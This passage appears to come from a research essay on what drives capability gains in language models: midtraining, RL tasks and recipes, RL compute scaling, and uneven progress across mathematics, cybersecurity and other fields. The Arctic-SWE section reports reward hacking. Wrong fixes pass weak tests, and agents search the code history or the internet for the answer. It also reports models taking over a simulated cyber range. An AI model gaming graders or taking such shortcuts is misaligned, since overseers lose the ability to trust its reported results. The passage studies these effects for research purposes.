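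Careful small trials may find a good data mix for a large run. Estimating how much of the gain between two frontier models came from midtraining would also require training a model of each size on the other's data. The largest experiment covered here that varies both size and data in this way is Baek and colleagues' comparison of 1-billion- and 3-billion-weight models.

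## Experiments on reinforcement-learning tasks

In the midtraining experiments, the gains from RL depended heavily on what the model had already learned. The same RL run that improved Qwen did little for Llama until Llama had trained on mathematical text. This could be because RL teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or because it makes the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If RL only adds reliability, the range of problems a model can solve comes from its earlier training, and RL environments deserve less credit for new abilities.

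Researchers try to tell the two apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for a large k, such as 128, measures what is within reach at all. If p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt, then

pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 and pass@128 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. If RL raises its success rate to 60% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average pass@1 rises to 30% and its average pass@128 falls to 50%.

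Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL-trained models did better than their base models (the same models before RL) when given a few attempts, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when given many. Other groups found that RL raised pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) even at large k, mostly with long training runs or on puzzles that the base model nearly always failed.

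### Problems just beyond the model's reach

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to reconcile these findings by controlling all of a model's training data. They trained models with 100 million weights from scratch on computer-generated word problems. The generator draws a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then writes it out as a story about animals in zoos, teachers in schools or films at a festival. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. Each training stage used a separate set of problems. An attempt counted as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right. This matters at pass@128 because a model with 128 attempts will often produce the right small whole number by luck.

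Pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Afterwards the model could solve nearly all such problems within 128 attempts, some of those with 11 to 14 operations, and very few with 15 to 20. Each RL run then used about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on. Yang Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern. On longer problems, the choice of RL tasks mattered. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems of that length, and by about 26 points on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in the model's training. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations taught the model almost nothing, because the model failed nearly every attempt.

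Zhang and colleagues also varied how many of the harder problems (8 to 10 operations) the model saw in pretraining, while keeping the RL tasks fixed. With 0.1% harder problems, RL added 5.9 points to pass@128 on the longest problems, compared with 22.1 points at 20% and 25.8 at 50%. They conclude that RL adds less once pretraining covers the range of problems thoroughly, but on the longest problems the gain levelled off without shrinking. Better pretraining also raised the final score, so the two stages complemented each other.

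Another experiment tested whether skills carry over to a new setting. In pretraining, the model saw zoo problems of every length but only two-operation school problems. RL then used both settings equally, at every length. RL failed to teach the model longer school problems when school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

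The 1% figure applies to this design and is probably not a general threshold. In one variant, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but came in every length, and RL on zoo problems alone improved performance on school problems. In another, pretraining included 1% of two-operation school problems, but RL used almost entirely zoo problems, and little carried over to school problems. Pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points once about 10% of the RL tasks were about schools.

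The team also compared midtraining with RL at equal compute. A token of midtraining text takes the usual six operations per weight, while a token in this RL set-up took ten: two to generate it, two to run an unchanged reference copy of the model, and six to train on it. With six attempts per problem and 2,048 tokens per attempt, one RL problem took as much compute as 20,480 tokens of midtraining text.

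Midtraining on worked solutions with 11 to 14 operations, followed by RL on the same kind of problem, beat RL alone by 10.8% on the longest problems. Pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations was highest when RL used a fifth of the compute, while pass@1 on the longest problems was highest when RL used four-fifths.

The 10.8% figure calls for caution because the main comparison sets one billion tokens of midtraining against 100 steps of RL, which the team's formula counts as 2.1 billion tokens. That formula may overstate how much compute RL used, since it counts every RL attempt at its maximum length, although answers in the team's RL runs on such problems averaged only about 300 tokens. An appendix repeats the comparison at matched budgets from 1 to 20 billion tokens. A mixture of midtraining and RL had the best pass@1 at every budget, so in this setting midtraining made the model more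 reliable for the same compute. At 8.4 billion tokens and above, however, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems, meaning that a long enough RL run let the model solve more of them within 128 attempts.

### Rare successes and new methods

A rise in pass@128 still doesn't prove that RL taught the model anything new. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) shows why, using larger models and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The study used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024. But on the BoxNet puzzle, the same training raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from only 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

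To find out what had changed, the team used a language model to sort answers to 240 questions by method. After RL training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 methods per question, down from 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from all 16 of the base model's answers to the same question. In one programming problem about finding nearby patterns in a text, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used a faster binary search.

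Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model lacked the method, because a method it uses 5% of the time will be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model in which an answer consists of choosing a method and then carrying it out. Under simplifying assumptions, long RL training leaves the model choosing only among the methods that its training problems favoured:

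new probability of a favoured method = old probability of that method / old probability of all favoured methods

The model's use of every other method drops to zero, so it can no longer solve test problems that only those methods solve. It becomes much better at a problem when the favoured set includes a method that works but was rarely used before. Suppose the base model uses the right method 0.05% of the time and always carries it out correctly, so that pass@1024 is about 40%. If RL raises that share to 1%, pass@1024 rises to nearly 100%, though the model has learned no new method.

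On this view, the dispute is partly about words. A language model gives some probability to almost any answer, so "could not solve it before" means that success was too rare to observe. Whether a success rate of one in a million counts as an ability makes little difference to users, who will almost never see a success without further training.

Chess allows a closer study of RL because a program can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and ran RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward only if every move was correct. On easy puzzles, RL mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves that it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought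 out correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Pass@1 rose with more RL at every model size tested. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and in some cases fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised it more than extra RL did.

The chess and arithmetic results agree on the main point. Where pretraining has covered a subject well, RL mostly improves reliability. RL expands the range of problems a model can solve when successes are rare but still common enough for some attempts to earn a reward. Most published benchmark scores are close to pass@1, so RL appears to produce large gains on problems the model could already sometimes solve after pretraining or midtraining.

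### Separating the recipe from the tasks

A developer who buys better environments will usually improve the training method at the same time. In *Arctic-SWE*, a project from the software company Snowflake, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two on one coding model, Alibaba's 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5-4B. The project's premise is that a new dataset can look good because the recipe in the comparison was badly tuned, much as a new optimiser can look faster than a badly tuned AdamW.

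As a basic check, the team first trained the model repeatedly on 160 programming tasks that it had solved at least once in four attempts, to see whether it could master them and keep solving them. Two public RL recipes reached about 70% success and then became unstable. One collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks, and the other fell from 70% to 36% within two updates before recovering.

Some faults were in how the recipes assigned credit. The program that runs a coding agent often repairs a badly formatted command and lets the attempt continue, so if the attempt succeeds, RL reinforces the formatting error too. Other faults were in the supporting software. The programs that generated the attempts stored part of the model's internal state less precisely than the training program did, so the two computed different probabilities for the same tokens. Each fix was already known, but together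 they brought the model to about 96% on the 160 tasks, where it stayed.

The Arctic-SWE team then trained on 3,606 unmodified tasks from R2E-Gym, a public collection. Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. FrogNano, which generates new tasks during training, had reached 61.5% from the same starting model with a budget of 256,000 attempts, against 43,520 for Arctic-SWE. FrogNano's developers reached only 48.0% to 53.4% when they used their own recipe on existing public tasks, which on its own would suggest that generated tasks add 8 to 13 points. The Arctic-SWE result suggests that a better recipe can achieve about as much with existing tasks, although the two projects drew those tasks from different collections.

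Snowflake attributes the rise to 62.0% to "the recipe alone", which is true in the sense that the team did no work on the data. But the 14.6-point gain is measured against the same model without RL, so it also includes whatever the 3,606 tasks and the compute contributed. To isolate the recipe, the team would have had to run a weaker recipe on the same tasks for the same number of attempts.

### What better tasks added

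The standard check on a public programming task confirms only that its tests fail before the human fix and pass after it. Liu, Wang and colleagues had another model write plausible but wrong fixes for 17,861 public tasks that had passed this check. In 5,351 of them (30%), a wrong fix passed the tests. In one example from Snowflake, the task is to rename a component from EnumMeta to EnumType. The tests check only that a program can import something called EnumType, so a single line that gives the old component a second name passes all 20.

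The audit kept 7,500 tasks, 1,233 of them with descriptions rewritten to state what the tests require. In a controlled comparison, the model trained on these tasks scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher at every checkpoint than one trained on 7,500 tasks that had failed the audit. This gap probably overstates the benefit of filtering, because about 42% of the tasks in an unfiltered pool would have passed.

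A second experiment has a cleaner control. The team strengthened the tests for 4,889 weakly tested tasks, leaving the descriptions and code unchanged, then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones. The model trained with stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. The model trained with weak tests appeared to do better on its own training tasks. By step 250, it solved 40.9% of them on every attempt, compared with 29.0% for the other model, but some of those successes were wrong fixes that passed the weak tests.

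Only the grader changed in that experiment, so the gain of at least 3.6 points came from the quality of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic. When they rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as correct answers, pass@1 on the longest problems rose by about 3 to 4 points, from 5.6%.

The final Arctic-SWE run used the 7,500 audited tasks and reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, three points above the run on unaudited tasks. The other benchmarks give a less clear picture:

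| Benchmark | Before RL | Unaudited tasks | Audited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.4 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 1 | 25.0 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, version 2 | 37.9 | 60.5 | 59.7 |
| Python problems in version 2 | 46.6 | 64.8 | 68.1 |

All the training tasks were in Python, which may explain why scores improved on the Python subset but not on the full benchmark. The team also used SWE-bench Verified to choose which checkpoint to report, which tends to inflate the score. The final run changed several training settings along with the tasks, and most comparisons are based on a single run. The 14.6 and 3.0 points therefore come from two successive steps, and their ratio doesn't measure how much recipes and data matter in general.

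An environment can also produce gains that are not real. The machine image for a programming task usually includes the code's full history, which contains the correct fix. In an RL run on a 9-billion-parameter model with the history left in place, the share of attempts that searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. In an audit of 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by a 27-billion-parameter model, 19 used the history or the internet as a shortcut, and the success rate was 65%, compared with 50% when both were blocked. Arctic-SWE blocked both during training and testing, so its scores are lower than they would be under the usual conditions.

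### Transfer between environments

How far each environment's lessons carry decides how many environments a developer needs. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models in five text-based environments: shopping on a website (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items from the game Minecraft (TextCraft), doing household chores (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI). They trained a model in one environment and tested it in all five. These are the average scores for the 7-billion-weight model, with the training environment on the left:

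| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Scores in the training environment rose by 15 to 65 points, and scores elsewhere rose by an average of 3.4. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 18 to 79 points in the training environment and 3.3 elsewhere.

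Skills carried over much better within a single environment. Training the 7-billion-weight model only on the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Much of what the model learned was probably how WebShop works, such as which commands it accepts and where useful information appears.

The average gain elsewhere is small, but the results vary widely between environments. Training in the other four environments raised the BabyAI score by 10.6 points on average but lowered the ALFWorld score by 1.4. Xi and colleagues attribute the difficulty of ALFWorld to its strict rules, since it answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens." The search skills from SearchQA helped in WebShop, where the score rose by 18 points. A model trained in BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step, came to depend on the list, and its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to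 10.3.

A single model could perform well in several environments after training in them. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than a model trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop performance barely fell. Training in all five environments one after another gave results close to mixing them in a single run. These runs didn't test whether training on a mixture helps in a new environment, because the mixed run included all five.

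*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Daixuan Cheng, Shaohan Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports broader transfer from a different design, RL in a plain virtual computer with a command line, a file editor and a button to finish. The model trained on general reading tasks, none about programming, with the background documents stored as files. The researchers report gains in mathematics, science, long documents, instruction following and software engineering, some of which remained when the model had no access to the computer.

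The shared interface may explain much of the difference from Xi's results. Command-line skills are useful in almost any field, whereas the commands for ALFWorld are useful only in ALFWorld. Some of the gain also came from fixing the models' initial weakness at using the computer. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46.0 in mathematics without the computer and 32.5 with it.

Mathematics training, which has no interface to learn, also carries over unevenly to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues found that training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems changed Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every test. The effect of RL tasks outside their own subject therefore depends partly on the model, and a gain measured on one developer's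 model is a poor guide to the gain on another's.

### How gains grow with RL compute

Environments and RL compute usually arrive together, since a developer with more tasks will also run more attempts. Several experiments hold the tasks fixed and increase only the compute. The largest is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-weight model and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The success rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

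R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of its total gain by ten times C_mid and 99% by a hundred times. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000.

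The order in which the model saw the problems mostly affected training speed, while computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The old recipe could not have reached 61% with any amount of compute, so the compute multiplier for the precision change is undefined at that level. An outsider comparing two such models could easily mistake a change in numerical precision for better training tasks.

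Most RL runs stop well before the ceiling, and in that range a simpler rule fits about as well:

R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here R_ref is the score at a reference compute C_ref, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same b points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this pattern for a commercial model, with pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks both rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. The rise in pass@16 differs from the flat curves in chess, but Meta measured pass@16 on tasks the model was training on.

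Gains of this kind take little compute at first. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute from there would raise the total for pretraining and RL by about a third. Another tenfold increase would bring RL to nearly four times the pretraining compute, but add the same number of points as the first.

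The value of RL compute also depends on pretraining. In the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could predict the score after RL from the model's prediction error at the end of pretraining. The slope b rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-weight language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. For a chess model with 20 million weights, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

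The same RL environments therefore add more capability after a larger pretraining run, so their share of the credit again depends on whether they are counted before or after scale.

The choice of tasks also affects the curve. Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps of two Qwen runs, then continued training to step 350. The run on mathematics alone kept to the straight line. The run with 5,000 added programming problems began to level off on several tests, and the straight line overestimated its scores. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for programming and planning.

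More compute on a fixed set of tasks can even lower a model's score. The Arctic-SWE recipe retires a task once the model solves it on all eight attempts. A 4-billion-weight model trained this way peaked at 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified at step 250 and fell to 55.6% by step 450. Its training score hardly changed, partly because it counted every retired task as solved. On a retested sample of retired tasks, the model's average score fell from 0.95 at step 350 to 0.85 at step 500. A 9-billion-weight model with the same tasks and settings stayed at 0.97. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep old skills while learning from the hard tasks that remained. If they are right, a larger model can learn more from the same environments before its developer needs new ones.

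## Uneven progress across mathematics, cybersecurity and other fields

Most experiments so far have used small models, because researchers can afford to train those more than once. For frontier models, outsiders can compare one model's progress in several fields. A bigger training run should raise ability in many fields together. If models improve more in mathematics than in history after developers start training heavily on mathematics, the extra gain probably comes from that training. Both scores come from the same model, so model size, training compute and architecture are the same for each.

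The calculation subtracts one change from another:

estimated effect of targeting = rise in the targeted field − rise in the untargeted field

Estimating the effect of targeted training by comparing gains in two fields requires assuming that both would have improved equally without it. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Suppose general improvement adds 12 points in mathematics and 8 in history, and mathematics training adds another 10 in mathematics and 3 in history because some of the reasoning carries over. Subtracting history's total gain of 11 from mathematics' gain of 22 gives an estimate of 11. This is close to the true 10 only because two errors nearly cancel. The larger general improvement in mathematics adds 4 points to the estimate, and the transfer to history subtracts 3.

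If the gains from mathematics training transferred equally to every field, a comparison between fields would estimate the training's effect as zero, and an outsider would attribute the whole gain to scale. Similar progress across fields is therefore weak evidence for scale. The comparison also needs independent evidence of which fields developers targeted, such as their products or public statements, because inferring the targets from fast progress would be circular.

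### Do fields normally move in step?

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Part of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, since almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Comparing progress across fields also requires knowing how much each field improved, which similar rankings don't show.

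Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models has a positive weight on every benchmark and accounts for about half of the variation. The post gives two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, and developers can only improve that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in a contingent world, a field with no targeted training would hardly improve, and there might be few such fields left for comparison.

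A weaker pattern in the same data slightly favours the contingent view. The largest component after the general one is associated with high scores on agent tasks and low scores on vision and advanced mathematics, and the five models that score highest on it are all Claude models. This component is only borderline significant, but later scores are consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's results in a field with that model's general index. Claude models have scored above their general level in software engineering across most generations. Their mathematics scores have been below that level, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of it.

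Comparing developers avoids some of the problems of comparing fields, because if mathematics were simply the easiest subject to improve, it would have been easiest for Anthropic too. The difference between developers, like the SWE-bench Verified and GeoBench scores that Ho and colleagues compared, suggests that companies' choices matter. It doesn't show whether the choice that mattered was midtraining text, RL tasks or something else.

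Growth rates vary more across fields than the correlations suggest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applies this measure to nine benchmarks. Horizons in contest mathematics, science questions and programming were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were doubling at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double, but it can't serve as an untargeted field for comparison because it runs on a different model that never shared the language models' pretraining.

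### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) provides the clearest cross-field result. It tracks four measures over time: the general capability index, METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML, a model writes code to classify data, with five attempts and no external tools.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checked how well each predicted the following six months. For the first three measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, one straight line through all the models predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

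Epoch AI's researchers suggest that progress on WeirdML did not speed up because recent RL training had not focused on its unusual set-up. WeirdML is a reasonable comparison because its scores had tended to rise with those on other benchmarks, and in the *Claudiness* analysis it carried nearly as much weight in the general component as any of them. It is also a programming test, so if the explanation is right, RL sped up progress in particular ways of working with code and did much less for code in general.

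The evidence has two large gaps. WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of slope is hard to detect. Its limit of five attempts also restricts how much a model can gain by working longer on a problem, and developers increased the compute used for answering in the same months that they increased RL. Rerunning old and new models with more attempts and with tools would help separate these effects. If WeirdML then showed the same jump, the limit on attempts had hidden it; if not, missing RL tasks would be the better explanation.

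The three accelerating measures also overlap. The general and mathematics indexes both include FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME. Epoch AI scaled both indexes to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so both rise by 20 points between those models by construction, and only a change of slope within one index is informative.

Extending the study to late 2026 would be difficult. METR has warned since May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September.

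### Cybersecurity and skill at code

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures models' cybersecurity skills with self-contained tasks such as reverse-engineering a program or breaking into a web application. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

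In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate for models released since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any one model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A Lyptus Research study with ten security professionals estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Two models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either AISI trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, leaves open whether they began a faster trend.

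Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tries to measure the size of that jump by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

These figures compare each model with earlier progress in cybersecurity, not with progress in other fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The index can show a sudden jump, such as the one in April, but not whether cybersecurity has improved faster than mathematics over several years. An early version of Mythos Preview has a cybersecurity score but no general score.

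Progress continued after April. In September, Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on a test of complete attacks was 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra. On the hard challenges in a set built from real software and hardware, it was 17% for Sol and 39% for Astra.

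In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was actively defending the network and that a configuration error gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI nevertheless sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow.

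AI progress in cybersecurity has clearly sped up, but so has progress in programming, and much of an attack consists of reading and writing code. AISI calculated from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is within the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months for cybersecurity. If developers' cybersecurity training had been the main cause, cybersecurity should have improved faster than software, but up to February it had not. The two measures overlap, though, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity.

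The April jump is harder to interpret. Adding Mythos Preview shortened METR's estimated doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, but one extra model moves a fitted trend very little, and METR's tasks are too short to measure the strongest models well. The small change is therefore weak evidence that the model advanced further in cybersecurity than in software.

Epoch AI's analysis found much stronger evidence of a jump in building working attacks on programs than in finding weaknesses in them. This pattern would fit cybersecurity training, because attacks often need specialist techniques, while finding weaknesses resembles ordinary code review. It would also fit a general gain in persistence, since building an attack means trying, failing and revising for hours. AISI's account of Zero Energy points towards general problem-solving, because the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments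 and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier test networks.

A better test would predict each model's cybersecurity score from its programming scores, based on how the two are related in models from developers known to have done little cybersecurity training. A model that had practised on cybersecurity tasks should beat the prediction, especially on techniques that ordinary software work never uses. If general coding skill were the whole cause, it would not. Developers' own explanations of their gains could also help, but outside measurements alone do not settle the cause.

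### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

Benchmarks are not the only place to look for uneven progress. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, from August 2026, asks whether the public record of new discoveries changed pace. It found a sharp acceleration in software vulnerabilities, a smaller and less certain one in mathematics, and no clear change in optimisation, meaning records for making programs and algorithms faster. Vulnerabilities showed the biggest change:

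| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026, to date | Of those, marked as AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

Vulnerability counts depend on how hard people search as well as on how well the models work. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to search their software. At 21 large organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, but could not tell how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the spending.

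Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in cURL, a software library that programmers had already searched heavily with other AI tools. Most of the AI-related rise in the number of vulnerabilities found in cURL must therefore have come from other tools and more searching. This is only partial evidence about the effect of better models, which could be separated from that of bigger budgets by comparing an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

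In mathematics, the number of combinatorics papers submitted each month to a public archive roughly doubled between January and July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. By August, AI had helped settle three problems from well-known lists, and METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is now much stronger, because in November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that METR had counted as open.

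METR's optimisation group included the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Human proofs had lowered it by only 0.0024 since 2010, to about 2.371. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 2.25, a reduction about fifty times as large. In November, it published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier (2026) describes both results in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

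METR's three-way comparison therefore needs revising, although the exponent arguably belongs with mathematics, since each record is a theorem. The other six optimisation series measure working programs, and in August none showed a clear change of pace. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 with no sign of speeding up. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total.

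Targeted training would explain this pattern if developers had trained more on mathematics and security than on optimisation, but METR offers other possible explanations. People may have spent more on running models in some fields, and better solutions may be harder to find in others. Records may also be incomplete, because AI companies have reasons to keep efficiency gains secret. OpenAI, for example, has credited a model with a project that made OpenAI's text generation over 15% more efficient. If optimisation increased inside the companies, public records would not show it, and the field would look untargeted because its gains were secret.

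### Easy to check and easy to rehearse

Developers have focused on mathematics and programming, and in both fields a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in fields without this property. Checkability partly explains developers' focus, since RL needs a grader. It becomes a rival explanation for the faster progress if checkable fields improve without any special training, for instance because a model can test its own work as it goes.

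Fields that are easy to check but that developers have neglected can show whether automatic checking alone speeds up progress. The closest examples are WeirdML and the optimisation records, since a program scores both. Progress on neither had clearly sped up when researchers last measured it, so automatic checking does not seem to be enough on its own. If a developer added specialised text and expert-written tasks in a field that is hard to check, such as legal drafting, and only that field moved ahead, the gain could be attributed to the data.

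Models have been poor at operating a computer through its screen, even though success is easy to check. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a field must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many copies of the same exercise in parallel and reset each one. A thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all practised the same purchase on its website. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but this takes a lot of labour.

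According to METR's figures, computer use was about two years behind mathematics and programming in early 2025, but its time horizon was growing at about the same rate. METR used two benchmarks, and the creators of one, OSWorld, had attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests that poor vision was part of the problem. Dwarkesh Patel also mentions the shortage of good image and video data in pretraining.

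If models get much better at using computers once developers have accurate copies of common applications, with pretraining unchanged, the obstacle was lack of practice. If they improve after developers add better visual data, the obstacle was perception. Both gains would come from targeted training material. Only an improvement that followed a larger general training run, with neither of those changes, would be evidence for scale. Inexpensive practice mostly affects which fields developers can target and how much that costs.

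### Saturated tests

A benchmark stops separating models once they all score near the maximum, and this can create a false difference in progress between fields. If the test for an untargeted field saturates first, that field appears to stall while the targeted one keeps rising. A saturated test in the targeted field instead hides that field's real lead.

Several of the cybersecurity benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 made the two models look alike, because both scored close to the maximum. Newer benchmarks that measure how well a model builds attacks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a difference between them. Scores can also saturate below 100% when some of a benchmark's problems are impossible. Epoch AI estimates that faulty descriptions make about 5% of the problems in CyberGym impossible.

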